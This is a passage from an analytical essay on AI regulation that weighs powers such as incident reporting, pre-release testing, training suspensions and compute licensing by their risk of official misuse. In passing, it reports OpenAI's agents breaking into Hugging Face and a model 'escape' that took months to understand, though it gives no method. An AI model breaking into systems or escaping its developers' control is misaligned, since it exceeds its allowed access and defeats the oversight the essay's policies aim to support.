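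#### All five in one bill

Suppose the powers would change the risk of serious abuse as follows. The numbers are invented and are in percentage points. Each power's effect is in addition to the effects of the powers above it, and the cost column includes any help to foreign rivals.

| Power | Risk removed | Risk added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring disclosure | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Testing before release | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
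| Stopping a release for 30 days, longer only if a judge agrees | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stopping training at an official's discretion | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Licensing computing power company by company | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| All five | 3.5 | 3.8 | −0.3 |

A legislator who had to accept or reject the whole bill should reject it, but she would then lose disclosure, testing and the 30-day stop, which together would have cut the risk by 1.2 points. A supporter who values disclosure could make the opposite mistake and accept the licences to get it. "Should government regulate AI?" is a bad question because either answer is worse than deciding on each power separately.

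### What a fear of repurposing has to show

Any power can be misused, so a general warning that officials might abuse this one doesn't distinguish it from a fire inspector's. Someone who wants to withhold a power because of repurposing should be able to show five things:

1. A specific route to misuse. She should be able to say which official would give which order, what excuse he would use and what the victim would lose.
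2. Why safeguards would not close it. If a judge or a deadline would stop the abuse, she has an argument for adding one to the bill.
3. Who would hold the control instead. This may be several people, as it was in June, when Anthropic decided about its models until Commerce did.
4. Why that holder is less dangerous. She has to judge the holder by its record and its incentives, as she judges the official.
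5. How easily each error could be undone. Wrongly granting the power and wrongly withholding it are both errors, and one may be much easier to correct.

Someone who argues for withholding a power doesn't need to prove that officials will abuse it. How they have used similar powers is good evidence, and so is their refusal to accept a safeguard that the power lacks.

Supporters of granting the power have a matching burden. Komesar and colleagues' warning against single-institution analysis applies equally to supporters who only list the companies' accidents. They should name the harm the power would prevent and explain why the default holder won't prevent it. They should also show that the officials likely to get the job could act in time, that a weaker power wouldn't do nearly as well, and that Congress could take the power back.

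Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it might well help with a similar escape. But OpenAI took about two months to understand what the agents were doing, and until then nobody would have known to ask Homeland Security for a shutdown. Inspectors with access to OpenAI's records might have helped more, and inspections would be harder to use against a critic than a shutdown order.

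Sometimes neither side can meet its burden of proof. Lawmakers should then prefer whichever choice would be easier to undo, which will often be a narrow power that expires.

### A power to withhold

Under a hypothetical bill, a cabinet secretary could suspend any company's training for as long as he thinks national security requires it. He wouldn't have to publish his reasons, and courts couldn't review them.

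The secretary could misuse the power to suspend training runs by punishing a developer that criticises the president. The secretary could suspend the developer's largest run and say that the evidence is classified. The developer's rivals would continue training, and a 90-day suspension could use up its whole lead over them.

The bill leaves out the safeguards that would stop the secretary. The developer could argue that he had violated the Constitution, but even that argument might fail. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) notes that Judge Rita Lin's ruling for Anthropic left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech. A secretary who cited only those choices would be harder to challenge.

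Lin's finding that the administration retaliated is strong evidence against giving this power to the officials involved, although the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim a month later. A secretary with a clean record would be a safer choice, but the law would stay in force after he left, and Congress can't choose his successor.

If Congress withholds the power, the developer's executives decide about their own training, and they might train a model that causes an irreversible catastrophe. This is a serious argument for the bill. However, a secretary who suspends training runs out of spite won't necessarily suspend the dangerous ones, and he might protect a dangerous run at a friendly company. His mistakes can also do lasting harm. Anthropic says the Pentagon's label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting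 of Anthropic* (2026), and winning in court doesn't bring back lost customers.

A careful secretary could also do most of the good with much less power. If he could suspend a run for 14 days after an escape and then had to persuade a judge, he could still stop a model that was visibly out of control. The fear of repurposing therefore justifies withholding the broad power, but there is still a good case for granting the narrow one. Granting the broad power might be justified if it were the only one Congress could pass and a disaster looked likely within weeks.

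### A power to grant

The same fear fails against a law that makes developers report serious incidents to a federal office.

An official could misuse such a law by defining "incident" so broadly that a critic was always in breach, or by leaking a report that embarrassed the company. Khan says that to work, a reporting rule needs a defined trigger, a time limit, a named recipient and confidentiality rules. Those requirements would also prevent much of the misuse. A vague definition, for example, would produce useless reports and give an official too much discretion.

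Without the law, the developer decides what to report beyond what states such as California require. Even California's attorney general says he can't get a full list of OpenAI's incidents. Other companies might be using the same flawed test environment and have no way of knowing.

Withholding the power wouldn't take much away from a vindictive official, either. In June, the Commerce Department acted on a tip from a private company, and it would have received the tip whether or not Congress had passed a reporting law.

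Mistakes made with a reporting power are also mostly easier to correct than the harm from not having one. A court can cancel an unfair fine, and Congress can narrow a bad definition. A leaked trade secret can't be made secret again, which is a reason to keep technical details out of the reports. But if a company doesn't report a flaw that let its model escape, the same flaw can let another company's model escape.

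Khan finds more agreement across the rival proposals on incident reporting than on anything else, since OpenAI's blueprint and a draft House bill both include it. She points out that a reporting rule would hardly cover open models, because their developers can't observe incidents. This gap makes reporting less useful but no more dangerous.

### Can either side rig the comparison?

Opponents and supporters of stop authority can each get the result they want by choosing whom to compare. Opponents can compare a vindictive president with a thoughtful chief executive, and supporters can compare a conscientious scientist at the Commerce Department with a reckless chief executive.

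The best protection is to describe both holders in the same way. If the opponent assumes an unusually bad official, she should also assume an unusually bad executive. Both sides should use records where they exist, and each should have to respond to how the other describes its preferred holder. This won't settle every dispute, and Sacks and Anthropic still disagree about how dangerous Fable's flaw was. The public record doesn't show who was right, but under this test, their disagreement is about a fact that an independent tester might be able to establish.

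Developers could also exploit the test by insisting that everyone else would be worse. A company that wants no regulator can point to the president, and it can point to China when somebody proposes a slowdown. These claims suit the company but can still be true, as Anthropic's complaints about arbitrary officials partly were.

A developer that makes such a claim should have to explain how it applies to the power in question. Competition with China is a relevant objection to a two-year halt in training, but hardly to incident reporting. A company that fears a vindictive president should welcome judicial oversight and a short time limit. If it opposes the power even with those protections, the president probably isn't its real concern. Officials deserve the same scepticism when they say a company's recklessness left them no choice.

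### Does waiting keep options open?

Lawmakers might accept all of this and still prefer to wait. They will know more about the technology in two years, and they won't have to take away a power they haven't granted.

Waiting to grant a power can be worth a lot. Suppose a stop authority has a 50% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 50% chance of doing 8 units of harm. Granting it today is worth 1 unit on average. If Congress could wait two years, learn whether the power would do good or harm, and grant it only if it would do good, waiting would be worth 5 units on average, minus any damage in the meantime. If that damage came to 1 unit, waiting would be worth 4 units, which is clearly better than granting the power today.

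But this assumes that Congress learns the answer and can still act on it. If the industry had become strong enough to block the law 70% of the time, the 5 units would shrink to 1.5, and waiting would be worth only 0.5. If nobody had made the companies disclose anything, Congress might know little more than it does today, despite the damage done while it waited.

In some ways, control over frontier AI has already become harder to change while lawmakers wait. Nobody can recall the weights that companies have published. Commerce has used export law once to switch off a frontier model, and it can cite that as precedent next time. In June, the developer that limited its release at the government's request said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future models. Such a process could become the norm before Congress has voted on it.

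Just Security expects that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to send further private, one-off letters. Cato warned that developers will have to keep watching for the next creative use of the law. Delaying broader rules therefore has a downside even for people who mainly want to protect companies from officials.

Granting a power can entrench control too. A licensing office would acquire staff, lobbyists and favoured companies that all have reasons to keep it going, so it is reasonable for Congress to wait before creating one. The same caution doesn't apply to disclosure. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that perhaps the chief task of frontier regulation for now is to reduce uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Reducing them also makes it worthwhile to wait on the stronger powers. Some of the evidence won't be available later, because investigators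 in 2028 can't study an incident that a company never recorded in 2026.
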